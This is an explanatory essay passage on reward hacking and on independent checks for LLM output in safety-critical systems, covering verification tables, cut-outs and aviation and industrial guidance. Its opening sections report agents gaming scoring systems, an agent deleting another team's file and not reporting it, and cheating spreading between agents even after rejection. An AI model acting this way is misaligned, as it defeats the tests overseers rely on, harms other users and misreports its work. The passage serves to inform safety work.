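A check is much less useful if the model can get around it. AI developers call it reward hacking when an agent satisfies the scoring system without properly doing the job, for instance by changing the program that marks its work.

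In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a reward-hacking test of 20 models in 25 scenarios. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, at 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did worst, at 62.8% (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

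These recent agents have far more freedom to act than GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 had in most coding tests, so the rates don't apply to the older models. The rates still matter for anyone who wants to use current agents in safety-critical work, because even 0.8% is one run in 125, and a company may run an agent thousands of times.

Cheating can also spread between agents. Vaid ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six leading models for *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026). When Vaid told the agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. After an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated.

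Developers can make cheating harder by keeping the final tests secret and preventing the agent from changing them. But an agent can still complete its task while doing damage that the tests don't cover, as with the deleted file.

### What an independent check has to do

In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI advised great care in high-stakes contexts. Depending on the application, it suggested human review, giving the model more context, or avoiding such uses. It also warned that GPT-4 could introduce security vulnerabilities into code and be confidently wrong. Before the final stage of training, the probabilities GPT-4 assigned to its answers on a multiple-choice test were a good guide to how often they were right. Final training weakened that link, so users of the released model could rely less on its confidence when deciding which answers to check.

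The best reply to all this is that human programmers make mistakes too, and safety engineering doesn't depend on their being right the first time. DO-178C allows this argument, because it requires separate formal approval for a software tool only if the tool replaces or automates part of the required process and nobody verifies its output. If an LLM only drafts code and the developers then carry out all the usual reviews and tests, they don't have to prove that the LLM itself is reliable.

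Checking a model's programs can greatly reduce the risk. If 10% of the programs are faulty and a check catches 99% of those, only one program in 1,000 will be both faulty and accepted. But the check has to catch 99% of the faults that this particular model makes. A second LLM may be a poor checker, since the EvalPlus tests suggested that different LLMs tend to fail on the same inputs. Human reviewers may also miss more faults than expected if the code looks competent.

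The available checks depend on what the model produces:

| Output | Possible check | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Program | machine-checked proof | mistakes in the specification |
| Program | tests that the model can't see or change | inputs that nobody tested |
| Plan with fully known rules | plan validator | wrong rules, or facts that change during the plan |
| Commands to a machine | separate safety cut-out | dangers it was not designed to detect |
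| List of hazards | review by several experts | hazards that all the experts overlook |

A simple safety cut-out, such as a switch that cuts the power to a heater above a certain temperature, works whatever the control program does, so the program's quality matters less. This approach needs a safe state that the machine can always reach. A heater is safe once it's off, but an aircraft in flight can't just switch off its controls. The harder it is for a system to reach a safe state, the more its developers have to know about the software before they use it.

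Plans can be harder to check than code because the world may differ from the planning problem's description of it. A validator can prove that a warehouse robot's plan follows the stated rules, but not that the aisle will still be empty when the robot gets there, so the robot also needs sensors and a way to stop.

In November 2025 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency opened a consultation on its first proposed rules for AI in aviation, which deal with the AI's trustworthiness. In December 2025 the American cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in several countries published guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers that control industrial equipment. They advised against letting LLMs make safety decisions and called for human oversight and systems that fail safely when the AI is wrong.
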